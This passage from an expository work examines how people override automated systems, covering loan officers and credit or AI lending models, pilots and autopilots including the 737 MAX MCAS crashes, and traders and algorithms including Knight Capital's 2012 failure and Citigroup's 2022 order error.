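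The researchers found no evidence that loans approved at an officer's discretion performed differently from other loans. This favors the officers, because one would expect loans that needed special approval to do worse. It could also mean that the banks had set their standards too high, or that their ratings distinguished poorly among medium-quality borrowers. In either case, approving some of these applicants at random might have worked just as well. Repayment records also don't cover the people officers refused.

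An experiment can better isolate the effect of discretion by giving it to some lenders and not others. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports such an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time. The service scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit.

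At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information about a customer. The other suppliers still saw a fixed number. The researchers followed both groups until February 2019.

The amount suppliers lent differed from the model's recommended limit by 62% on average, although for a quarter of the loans there was almost no difference. Some employers required staff to follow the recommendation, while others allowed departures if a senior manager approved. After the slider appeared, the suppliers who had it showed an 18% larger increase in departures from the model than the control group did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend noticeably more in total.

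The suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. All of the improvement came from private companies with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for customers that were easier to look up. A supplier who deals with an obscure company every week may know things about it that are missing from the model's data, but this advantage shrinks as more information about the company goes online.

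Discretion had a different effect when suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks than the control group, but their later sales orders grew more. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, but a supplier might accept some late payments to win business, so an override that led to late payments could still benefit the supplier.

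Suppliers in both groups could depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than with none. It also ended three months after the slider's release, too soon to show the longer-term effects on a supplier's loans.

A field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University suggests that which cases loan evaluators override matters more than how many. Lu explains in a 2026 ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that some evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Showing the factors did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more likely to improve the decision.

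The algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations that seemed self-contradictory, such as advice to reject an applicant when most of the listed factors were favorable. Disagreeing with the algorithm too much made decisions worse. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer creditworthy people without significantly increasing the number of risky applicants approved.

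### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. Loan officers assessed the applicants from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made every decision alone. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations.

The AI had been able to accept risky borrowers by charging them higher interest. After Chinese regulators capped interest rates, it rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. Managers brought back human judgment to solve this problem, so they wanted officers to overrule some of the AI's rejections.

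Loan officers have real means of overriding the AI's recommendations. The AI analyzes more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer can ask about a lawsuit, for instance, and learn that the applicant is the one suing.

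The researchers analyzed roughly 18,500 loans from 2024. The AI had recommended denial for 60.9% of them, so officers had overruled it to make most of these loans. The 60.9% is a share of approved loans, so it cannot be compared with the OCC's low-side rate, which is a share of the applicants below the cutoff. For every 1,000 loans in the sample, officers approved 609 that the AI had advised against. The low-side rate would be 50% if the AI had advised against 1,218 applicants in all, but 10% if it had advised against 6,090. Because the data include only approved loans, they cannot show the actual low-side rate, and they contain no high-side overrides.

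Officers also changed the terms. On average they lent about 162,000 yuan where the AI had recommended 127,000, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17. Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms and found that the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. A small number of very bad loans lowered that average. Officers improved on the AI's terms in 52% of cases, and the median effect was almost zero.

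The AI recommended an amount, a rate and a term even for people it advised rejecting, and the researchers used those terms for comparison. This estimate therefore doesn't measure what the company lost by overruling the AI's rejections. If the company had followed a rejection, it would have made no loan and earned no interest, so an officer's loan could earn less than one on the AI's terms and still leave the company better off than a refusal. The estimate also leaves out the officers' salaries.

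The comparison depends on how borrowers would have behaved on terms they never received. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have repaid the same proportion of a loan on the AI's terms. This overstates the AI's performance if borrowers would have refused its higher rates or had trouble paying them, and understates it if the AI's smaller loans would have been easier to repay. The average effect is only 0.5%, so either error could change whether officers appear to help or hurt.

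Officers helped more when their notes contained soft information. For example, when a borrower's family was willing to help with repayment, the officer's contribution was higher by about 0.9% of the amount lent. It was lower by about 1% when the officer and the borrower came from the same hometown, and by 1.4% when the borrower also had loans from other institutions, which makes a case harder to judge. Officers also did slightly worse in the half hour before dinner. These are correlations, and officers may write longer notes about borrowers who are better risks anyway, but the pattern fits the idea that people can add soft information to a score and are less useful when a case is hard to judge or their own judgment is impaired.

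Pay also affected officers' decisions. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues made less profitable decisions. From July 2024, the company gave equal weight in evaluations to the number of an officer's loans and their default rate. After that, soft information improved results more, and hometown ties harmed them less. Complicated cases and fatigue harmed results more, perhaps because officers were trying harder to judge each loan.

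### When lenders are stricter than the software

Mortgage lenders in the United States often depart from automated advice in the opposite direction. Most of their loans go through programs run or backed by government bodies, whose software checks whether an application meets the program's rules. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records to compare the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions. Lenders sometimes refused applicants whom the software had approved, the mortgage equivalent of a high-side override.

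Many of these refusals come from the lender's own additional requirements, known as overlays, such as a higher minimum credit score than the program's. In their 2024 working paper, Bhutta and colleagues explain that a lender may impose overlays even when the government guarantees the loan, because it fears having to take the loan back or being sued. The OCC calls these refusals policy overrides. The person who turns the applicant down may agree with the software but have no power to approve the loan.

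The software cannot use an applicant's race, but a lender's departures from its recommendations might still be biased. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Once the researchers accounted for the software's recommendation and for risk factors such as credit score and debt, the gap in denial rates relative to White applicants fell to about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

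Bhutta and colleagues then compared lenders and found that the gap was close to zero at the least strict ones and larger at stricter ones, whose loans performed better than the recorded risk factors would predict. The researchers take this as a sign that strict lenders were responding to real risks missing from the data, such as low savings, and that the remaining gap overstates unequal treatment. They also point out that strict rules can disproportionately hurt minority applicants even when a lender applies them equally. Such rules may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the risk. A high-side override rate would not show whether a lender refused applicants out of prejudice, sensible caution or fear of a lawsuit.

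### Changing the score instead of overruling it

An officer who wants to approve someone with a low score does not always need an override, because the score depends on what the officer types in. If an applicant scores 196 against a cutoff of 200, the officer could count an uncertain bonus as regular income, leave out an occasional expense, and run the application again. If the new score is 201, the bank's records show an ordinary approval.

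Some lenders try to prevent poor judgment by taking discretion away from officers and relying only on hard information. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied such loans in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* and found that removing discretion had its own consequences, because officers still had incentives and the bank could not fully verify the information. An officer paid by loan volume has a reason to settle every doubtful figure in the applicant's favor. Some banks therefore have a risk manager, who is not usually paid this way, approve the officer's assessment.

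In 1997, the OCC warned that lenders could discriminate even when the score alone decided the outcome, if staff interpreted applicants' information subjectively before entering it or helped only some applicants improve their applications. A strict limit on overrides may make this worse, because an officer who has reached the limit can still get a loan approved by changing the inputs.

Altered inputs also distort the evidence about the model. If the applicant whose score went from 196 to 201 defaults, the bank's reports will count the loan as a model error. A bank can look for altered inputs by saving every version of an application and checking whether an unusual number of final scores fall just above the cutoff.

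Overrides can disappear from the records in other ways. Immergluck warned that mortgage lenders could let outside brokers do the overriding, so that the lenders recorded few overrides or none. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, moving the slider changed the credit report itself. Many suppliers needed that report to approve a loan, so after a change the paperwork would match the decision. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts suppliers lent.

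### Override rates follow management's aims

Frequent overrides of credit scores may mean that the model predicts badly, or that it predicts something other than what the lender wants. The Federal Reserve committee behind the San Francisco Fed collection took them as a sign that the score did not fit the lender's own policies or goals.

The OCC bulletin describes a bank with such a mismatch. The bank wants credit card customers who will carry large balances and pay interest on them. People who pay in full every month have excellent credit scores but earn the bank little, so it turns some of them away. It also accepts some people with low credit scores because a second model predicts that they will borrow heavily. Judged by the credit score alone, these decisions count as many overrides on both sides of the cutoff, even though the bank may have complete confidence in the score as a prediction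 of default.

Managers can also design a review that looks for errors in only one direction. In the San Francisco Fed collection, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank describes a weekly committee that reviewed every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. The committee could reverse denials but did not review approvals, so it would never produce a high-side override, however many risky loans the bank was making.

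The Chinese lender's officers overruled so many rejections because the company needed more loans than its AI would approve. Managers could instead have lowered the AI's standard for approval. Many of the same borrowers would then have received loans without an override, but nobody would have met them first.

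## Pilots and autopilots

An airline captain has about as much formal authority over a machine as anyone. Section 91.3 of the US flight rules (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on how the aircraft is operated. In an emergency, the pilot may break the other flight rules as far as the situation requires. A captain who dislikes what the autopilot is doing can take over, whereas a loan officer who disagrees with a credit score has to enter a reason code and may need a manager's approval.

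The rule settles disputes between the captain and other people, such as an airline manager. It has no effect on the aircraft's computers, which respond to a pilot's inputs as the manufacturer designed them to. A pilot's real authority therefore differs between aircraft types, and even between systems on the same aircraft.

### What happens when a pilot takes over

Pilots give the autopilot targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a whole route, and the autopilot moves the controls to meet them. To take over, a pilot presses a button on the control wheel or sidestick. The autopilot releases the controls, and a warning sounds so that both pilots know it is off. A second press silences the warning.

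A pilot who disconnects the autopilot takes over the aircraft in whatever state the autopilot left it. This includes the trim, a tail setting that balances the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. The autothrottle is a separate system and may still be controlling engine power.

Autopilots also disconnect by themselves, for instance when they lose reliable sensor data. A simple count of disconnections would include these cases, although the pilot has not overruled anything. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a panel of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, describes accidents in which crews flew badly after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected. Some of the crews had not noticed the disconnection.

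Pushing against the autopilot is riskier than disconnecting it. On many aircraft, a firm enough push makes the autopilot disengage. If it stays engaged, it may counteract the push as it would a gust of wind. In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally selected a mode that commands a climb. The crew still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward, and the autopilot countered by trimming the tail to raise the nose. By the time the crew gave up on the landing, the aircraft was so far out of trim that it climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled.

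This accident and others led the US regulator to study how crews and cockpit automation interact (FAA, 1996). US rules now require that an autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it. The Nagoya crew had plenty of strength to override the automation, but the way they tried to do it made their problem worse.

### Limits that force can and cannot exceed

Many modern airliners also limit what a pilot can do when flying by hand. In these fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can be programmed with envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles at which it flies safely.

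When a pilot pulls back hard as the aircraft slows down, the wings meet the air at a steeper and steeper angle, called the angle of attack. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. On a fly-by-wire Airbus in its normal mode, the computers keep the angle from passing a set maximum, however hard the pilot pulls on the sidestick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the control column gets heavier as the aircraft nears the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. The Airbus computers also enforce a maximum bank angle, while the Boeing controls resist a steep bank but let the pilot override them.

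The Airbus design lets a pilot who is about to hit a hillside pull all the way back without worrying about stalling. The PARC/CAST working group cites accident investigators' finding that this protection "played a positive role" when an Airbus lost both engines and landed on the Hudson River in New York in 2009. The argument for Boeing's design is that the computers may be wrong, or the pilot may need to exceed a limit to avoid something worse.

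Computers are most likely to be wrong when a sensor gives them bad data. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying near Perth, Australia, suffered an in-flight upset because its software accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The data reached both the autopilot and the main flight computer. The aircraft's documents gave the crew no instructions for this failure, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and skill. On an Airbus, if a faulty sensor overstates the angle of attack, the plane's automatic protection may push the nose down when the pilot is right to want it up.

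An Airbus crew can remove the limits by switching off some of the units that feed data to the flight computers, which puts the aircraft into a less protected mode. But working out which units to switch off takes time they may not have. On a Boeing, a pilot who meets resistance can overcome it by applying more force to the same control.

A limit that no pilot can exceed prevents mistaken overrides, but it also blocks some that would have corrected an error. Which design is better depends on whether the computers or the pilots are wrong more often at the limit. A frightened pilot pulling back close to a stall is often wrong, which favors the Airbus approach, at least as long as the sensors work.

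### Which actions count as overrides

Pilots routinely change what the automation is doing, and most of these changes don't stem from disagreement with it. For example, a pilot may disconnect the autopilot because they planned to land by hand.

Pilots also give the autopilot new targets. When an air traffic controller tells the crew to turn left or stop climbing, for example, a pilot turns a knob to comply. The PARC/CAST working group, drawing on audits in which observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights, reports that only one flight in ten goes exactly as the crew entered it in the flight management computer. If every departure from the programmed plan counted as an override, 90% of flights would include one, even though in most cases the computer was following the plan correctly until the plan changed.

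Some new targets are closer to overrides. The audits showed that pilots regularly had to switch to simpler autopilot modes, often using the speed brakes as well, to follow air traffic control instructions that the computer could not easily handle. One airline described a restriction that pilots could enter without any sign of a problem, but that would make the computer's guidance wrong. A pilot who notices the error and selects a different descent has corrected the computer without disconnecting the autopilot.

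The closest equivalent to a loan officer's override is an unplanned takeover, in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot because of what it is doing or failing to do. An airline can use flight recorder data to count disconnections, but the data do not show why the pilot disconnected the autopilot.

Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, tried to find helpful interventions of this kind for NASA. They searched flight data for moments when an aircraft seemed to be heading for trouble but avoided it. In one flight, a pilot selected a different speed early in the approach, and the aircraft avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet. In another, the crew avoided the same problem by slowing their descent. The data showed what the pilots had done, but the researchers concluded they would need the pilots' accounts to learn why. Airlines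 have few such accounts because their safety reports cover what went wrong. Pilots also told the researchers that they didn't report such adjustments because they saw them as part of the job.

### Five minutes by hand

*Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from RASG-PA, a group of aviation authorities and companies in the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines fly by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Five minutes would be about 4% of a two-hour flight.

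Time spent flying by hand doesn't measure how often pilots override the autopilot. A pilot could fly by hand for five minutes on every flight of a career and never take over from an autopilot that was doing something wrong. Pilots nearly always take off by hand, before the autopilot is engaged, and most of their other manual flying comes just before landing. In a survey of 5,650 pilots by the airline association IATA, which the advisory summarizes, 28% of those in Latin America and the Caribbean said their recent manual flying had been limited to takeoff and landing. Only 1% had flown by hand in high-altitude cruise.

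Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that many of the more than 20 airlines surveyed discourage or even forbid optional hand-flying on passenger flights. Some pilots also avoid it because they fear that software monitoring the flight data will flag small deviations. If pilots at these airlines rarely disconnect the autopilot, the reason may be company policy more than satisfaction with the autopilot. Regulators and safety groups have urged airlines to allow more practice, mainly to keep pilots' skills from fading.

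Malfunctions are a better guide to how often pilots have to step in. In the cockpit audits, the PARC/CAST working group found that a malfunction posed a threat on 20% of normal flights. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of the accidents it reviewed, but in more than half of the major incidents, in which the crew had prevented an accident. These figures come from different kinds of records, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, if malfunctions are as common on ordinary flights as in accidents, crews must be handling nearly all of them successfully.

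ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the magazine of the US pilots' union, turns the 20% into a striking statistic. Between 2007 and 2016, about 629,000 jet flights worldwide ended safely for every one that had an accident. The article calculates that pilots intervened to keep a flight safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The number works out if human error plays a part in 80% of accidents, which Holbrook and colleagues give as the upper end of the usual estimates:

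629,000 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The calculation assumes that every malfunction would have made the flight unsafe if the pilots had not stepped in. Some surely would have, but others were minor faults that the crew fixed by reading a checklist and flipping a switch, and backup systems might have coped with some of the rest. The figure also counts repairs to all kinds of equipment, so it cannot show how often pilots overruled an autopilot. It is good evidence that pilots do much more than watch, but finding out how many accidents they prevent would require knowing what would have happened without them.

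Pilots don't always step in when they should. The PARC/CAST working group found that in about a quarter of accidents the pilots had been overconfident in the automation, and that some had been reluctant to intervene. This share is weak evidence of how common such reluctance is on ordinary flights, because crews can let an autopilot's mistake pass many times without having an accident.

### A required intervention that crews seldom make

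The go-around, in which the crew gives up a landing, climbs away and tries again, is the one intervention for which airlines have both a clear rule and a count of the occasions when it applied. Airline policy requires a go-around when the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is nearing the runway at the wrong speed or height or is not lined up to land.

The go-around is a useful comparison because highly trained pilots have the authority and instructions to abandon a landing, and a strong personal interest in staying alive. It is not an override of automation, however, because the pilots may be flying by hand and the plan they abandon is their own. They may even use the autopilot to fly the climb.

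Pilots rarely abandon an unstable approach and go around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, report that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95 to 97% of those cases. They argue that no other single decision could reduce accidents as much as the decision to go around. An earlier study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the end or side of the runway, concluded that going around would have prevented 83% of them. But just over half of the landing excursions followed an approach that was stable until the landing itself, so going around from every unstable approach would not have prevented those.

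The cockpit audits show why crews might think the rule is too strict. Of the unstable approaches in the PARC/CAST working group's data, 87% ended in a normal landing. Another 10% ended in a safe landing that broke some limit, for instance by touching down slightly too far along the runway. The remaining 3% ended in a go-around, and 98% of those go-arounds also broke some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

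With an unstable rate of 4%, this gives the following results for every 10,000 approaches:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Stable approaches | 9,600 |
| Unstable, then a normal landing | 348 |
| Unstable, then a safe landing outside some limit | 40 |
| Unstable, then a go-around | 12 |

A pilot who has landed safely from every unstable approach has good reason to expect another safe landing, but that experience is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one unstable approach in 100,000 ended in a crash that a go-around would have prevented, almost no pilot would ever see one, but an airline industry with tens of millions of flights a year would have several such crashes annually. Go-arounds are risky too, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing is more dangerous, and they suspect that the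 existing criteria require go-arounds from some approaches that carry very little risk.

Their project surveyed 2,340 pilots, who described their most recent unstable approach or go-around. The researchers randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both to recall one or the other, to make the two decisions easier to compare. Pilots did not see the criteria as realistic and were largely unaware of the risks of continuing an unstable approach. Managers seemed even less concerned. Only 164 of 880 visits to the managers' survey site led to a completed survey. The researchers took this as an early sign of disengagement, but acknowledged that the managers who replied might not be typical.

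The researchers recommended more realistic criteria and alerts that sound automatically when an approach is unstable. They also asked airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. When nobody follows up, pilots learn to treat the rule as optional, even though it is in the manual.

### An override that certification took for granted

Some designs are safe only if the pilot overrides the automation in time. The Boeing 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that trimmed the aircraft nose-down when the angle of attack was too high. It was active only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. Disconnecting the autopilot with the flaps up therefore enabled MCAS rather than stopping it.

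MCAS could activate on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing knew it might activate by mistake and used a simulator to test how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, lists four assumptions behind this work. The first was that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls. The second was that countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength. The third was that pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by trimming, and the fourth was that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

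FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. On that basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how reliable the system had to be, so by counting on the pilot, Boeing could give the aircraft less protection from a bad sensor.

Pilots could overrule MCAS in two ways. They could press the trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. They could also flip two cutout switches that disconnected the trim motor. This stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the trim switches, so the pilots had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column, an instinctive response, did not stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it would have stopped the motor in most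 cases of unwanted nose-down trim.

A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on three flights in 2018 and 2019.

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Trimmed against MCAS several times, used the cutout switches, switched them back on, saw the problem return, and cut the motor out again | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but not fully the last few times | Crashed, killing all 189 people on board |
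| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Trimmed against MCAS twice, used the cutout switches, and later apparently switched them back on | Crashed, killing all 157 people on board |

The Lion Air 610 crew would have had an excellent override rate, because for most of the flight they correctly countered every wrong nose-down command from MCAS, an automated flight-control system. But MCAS could keep issuing the command indefinitely, and the crew had to counter it every time. They needed to stop the system altogether, and Boeing had not told pilots that it existed.

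After that crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, which stopped MCAS but didn't reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it wasn't working. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief uses of the electric trim, which would have been possible only with the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

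The NTSB focused on Boeing's simulator tests, which had moved the tail as MCAS would but had not simulated the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several emergencies they were dealing with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. When the NTSB announced its recommendations, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, pointed out that the agency had not judged the pilots.

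The safe Lion Air flight shows that the override was possible, but even that crew trimmed against MCAS several times before using the cutout switches, and then turned them back on once. Although three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would have succeeded, they show that Boeing could not treat an immediate and correct response as certain.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure whenever their safety case assumes that pilots will respond immediately. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing these assumptions, because the guidance that allowed them also applied to other aircraft.

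### Leaving the machine in charge

Sometimes the right decision is to leave the automation in control. Garmin's Autoland is meant for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. It can choose an airport, talk to air traffic control in a synthetic voice and land a small aircraft without help. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026.

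Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. *King Air lands itself at KBJC* (General Aviation News, 2025) reports that the pilots also lost contact with air traffic control and that Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft landed itself safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. In a statement quoted in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025), the FAA confirmed the lost communication and the activation but did not say whether the pilots could have flown the aircraft.

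Autoland's automated messages indicated that the pilot was incapacitated. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots were able to fly and had deliberately left Autoland in control as a "conservative judgment". They could have cancelled it and flown the aircraft themselves.

If the operator's account is right, the crew could have overridden Autoland and chose not to. Losing cabin pressure at 23,000 feet can impair a pilot's thinking before the pilot notices, so leaving a working system in control was a sensible precaution. But the operator has an interest in presenting its pilots as capable, and it praised their "exceptional judgment" in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). Even a perfectly accurate record of the controls could not show whether the crew chose not to intervene,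 because it would also contain no overrides if both pilots had been unconscious.

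## Traders and trading algorithms

Unlike a pilot who disconnects the autopilot, a trader who stops a fast trading algorithm cannot take over its work, because nobody can place hundreds of orders a second by hand. The trader can only stop the algorithm, slow it down or change its instructions, and the firm still owns whatever the algorithm has already bought. People therefore control fast trading mostly before it starts, by deciding what the algorithm may do.

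### Where a trader can step in

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which choose what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which place the orders.

Suppose a fund wants to sell a million shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so an execution algorithm splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders. One common algorithm, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sizes the child orders by how heavily the share usually trades at each time of day, and may take all day to finish.

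A person can act at five points. The windows below are rough, because they depend on the strategy and the market.

| What the person does | Intervention window | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sets limits and other parameters | Hours to weeks before trading starts | Nothing has happened yet |
| Approves a large order | From the confirmation screen until the click | Nothing has happened yet |
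| Pauses or cancels a running order | Seconds for a small order, up to a day for a large one | Child orders that have already traded |
| Uses a kill switch | For each order, until someone trades against it, which can take far less than a second | Completed trades |
| Overrules an investment model's positions | Hours to weeks at a slow-trading fund | The cost of trading back, if the fund has already bought |

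RTS 6 describes a kill switch, or "kill functionality", as the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately. The races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London were too fast for anyone to press one, so a trader can influence an order in such a race only through settings chosen beforehand.

When software blocks an order because it exceeds a preset limit, that isn't a human override. A firm that controls its trading well through such limits can therefore have an override rate of zero.

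### What the rules require

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), relies mostly on limits set in advance. A broker must have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders of an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must operate these financial controls itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule does not mention a kill switch or set a deadline for alerts.

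RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits before an algorithm goes live. These cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. The regulation sets out in much more detail what people must be able to do once the algorithm is running. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team independent of that trader must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and the firm must have a kill switch.

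Firms must also have a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, shuts the system off until a designated employee turns it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, the throttle turns a switch into a gate, because trading stops unless someone acts, so a person has control without having to notice a problem first.

Traders sometimes have good reason to send an order that a control has blocked. RTS 6 allows this only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Traders cannot override the control on their own, because the risk management team must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it.

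ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity, whoever approved it. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by arguing that a trader authorises every order.

### Knight Capital looks for the fault

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, describes how Knight lost control of its order router on August 1, 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a program for small investors' orders that day, and Knight had written new code to take part. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the code, and nobody checked the work.

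The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders for the new program activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. But in 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg, so the function now kept sending child orders indefinitely.

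In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

When the market opened, senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed in less than a second at that morning's average pace of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it showed inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

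Knight could have disconnected the router from the market, but left it connected while technology staff tried to find the cause. The failure came on the new code's first day, so the code was an obvious possible cause. In one attempted repair, staff removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

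The staff could have stopped the router without knowing what was wrong with it, and, like the 737 MAX crews, they needed to. The case for stopping first depends on the cost of a needless stop. Suppose that needlessly disconnecting the router for five minutes would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business and compensation to customers. Leaving a faulty router connected for those five minutes cost about $50 million. Knight should then have disconnected it if there was more than a 1 in 11 chance that the router was at fault.

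The employees could not easily have done this calculation on the day because they did not know how fast the firm was losing money. Managers could have done it in advance and written down when to disconnect, but the SEC found that Knight had no such guidance and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The firm already knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some strategies, triggered by their profit and loss limits.

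An automatic limit would have helped Knight more than a faster alert. Knight made about 7,400 trades every five seconds at the morning's average pace. An alert that just met the five-second deadline later set by RTS 6 would have arrived after that many trades, and the person who received it would still have had to decide what to do. An account limit that blocked new orders could have stopped the router before anyone read the alert.

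Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". If those emails count as a usable sign of trouble, staff had an earlier chance to intervene. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who did would also have had to know that an unused function should not have been producing errors.

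The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the market access rule. In its order, the SEC also criticised how Knight had handled a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send orders by mistake.

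### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The warnings at Knight never reached employees in a form they could use, so nobody overrode them. Ten years later, software at Citigroup's London trading arm detected much of the problem in time, but a trader overrode it.

On May 2, 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for the value and quantity of a basket of shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), the UK Financial Conduct Authority's decision against the trader's firm. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index priced at more than $7,600 a unit, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

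The trader then checked the size of the basket, but a data feed was down and the software had used −1 in place of the price. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

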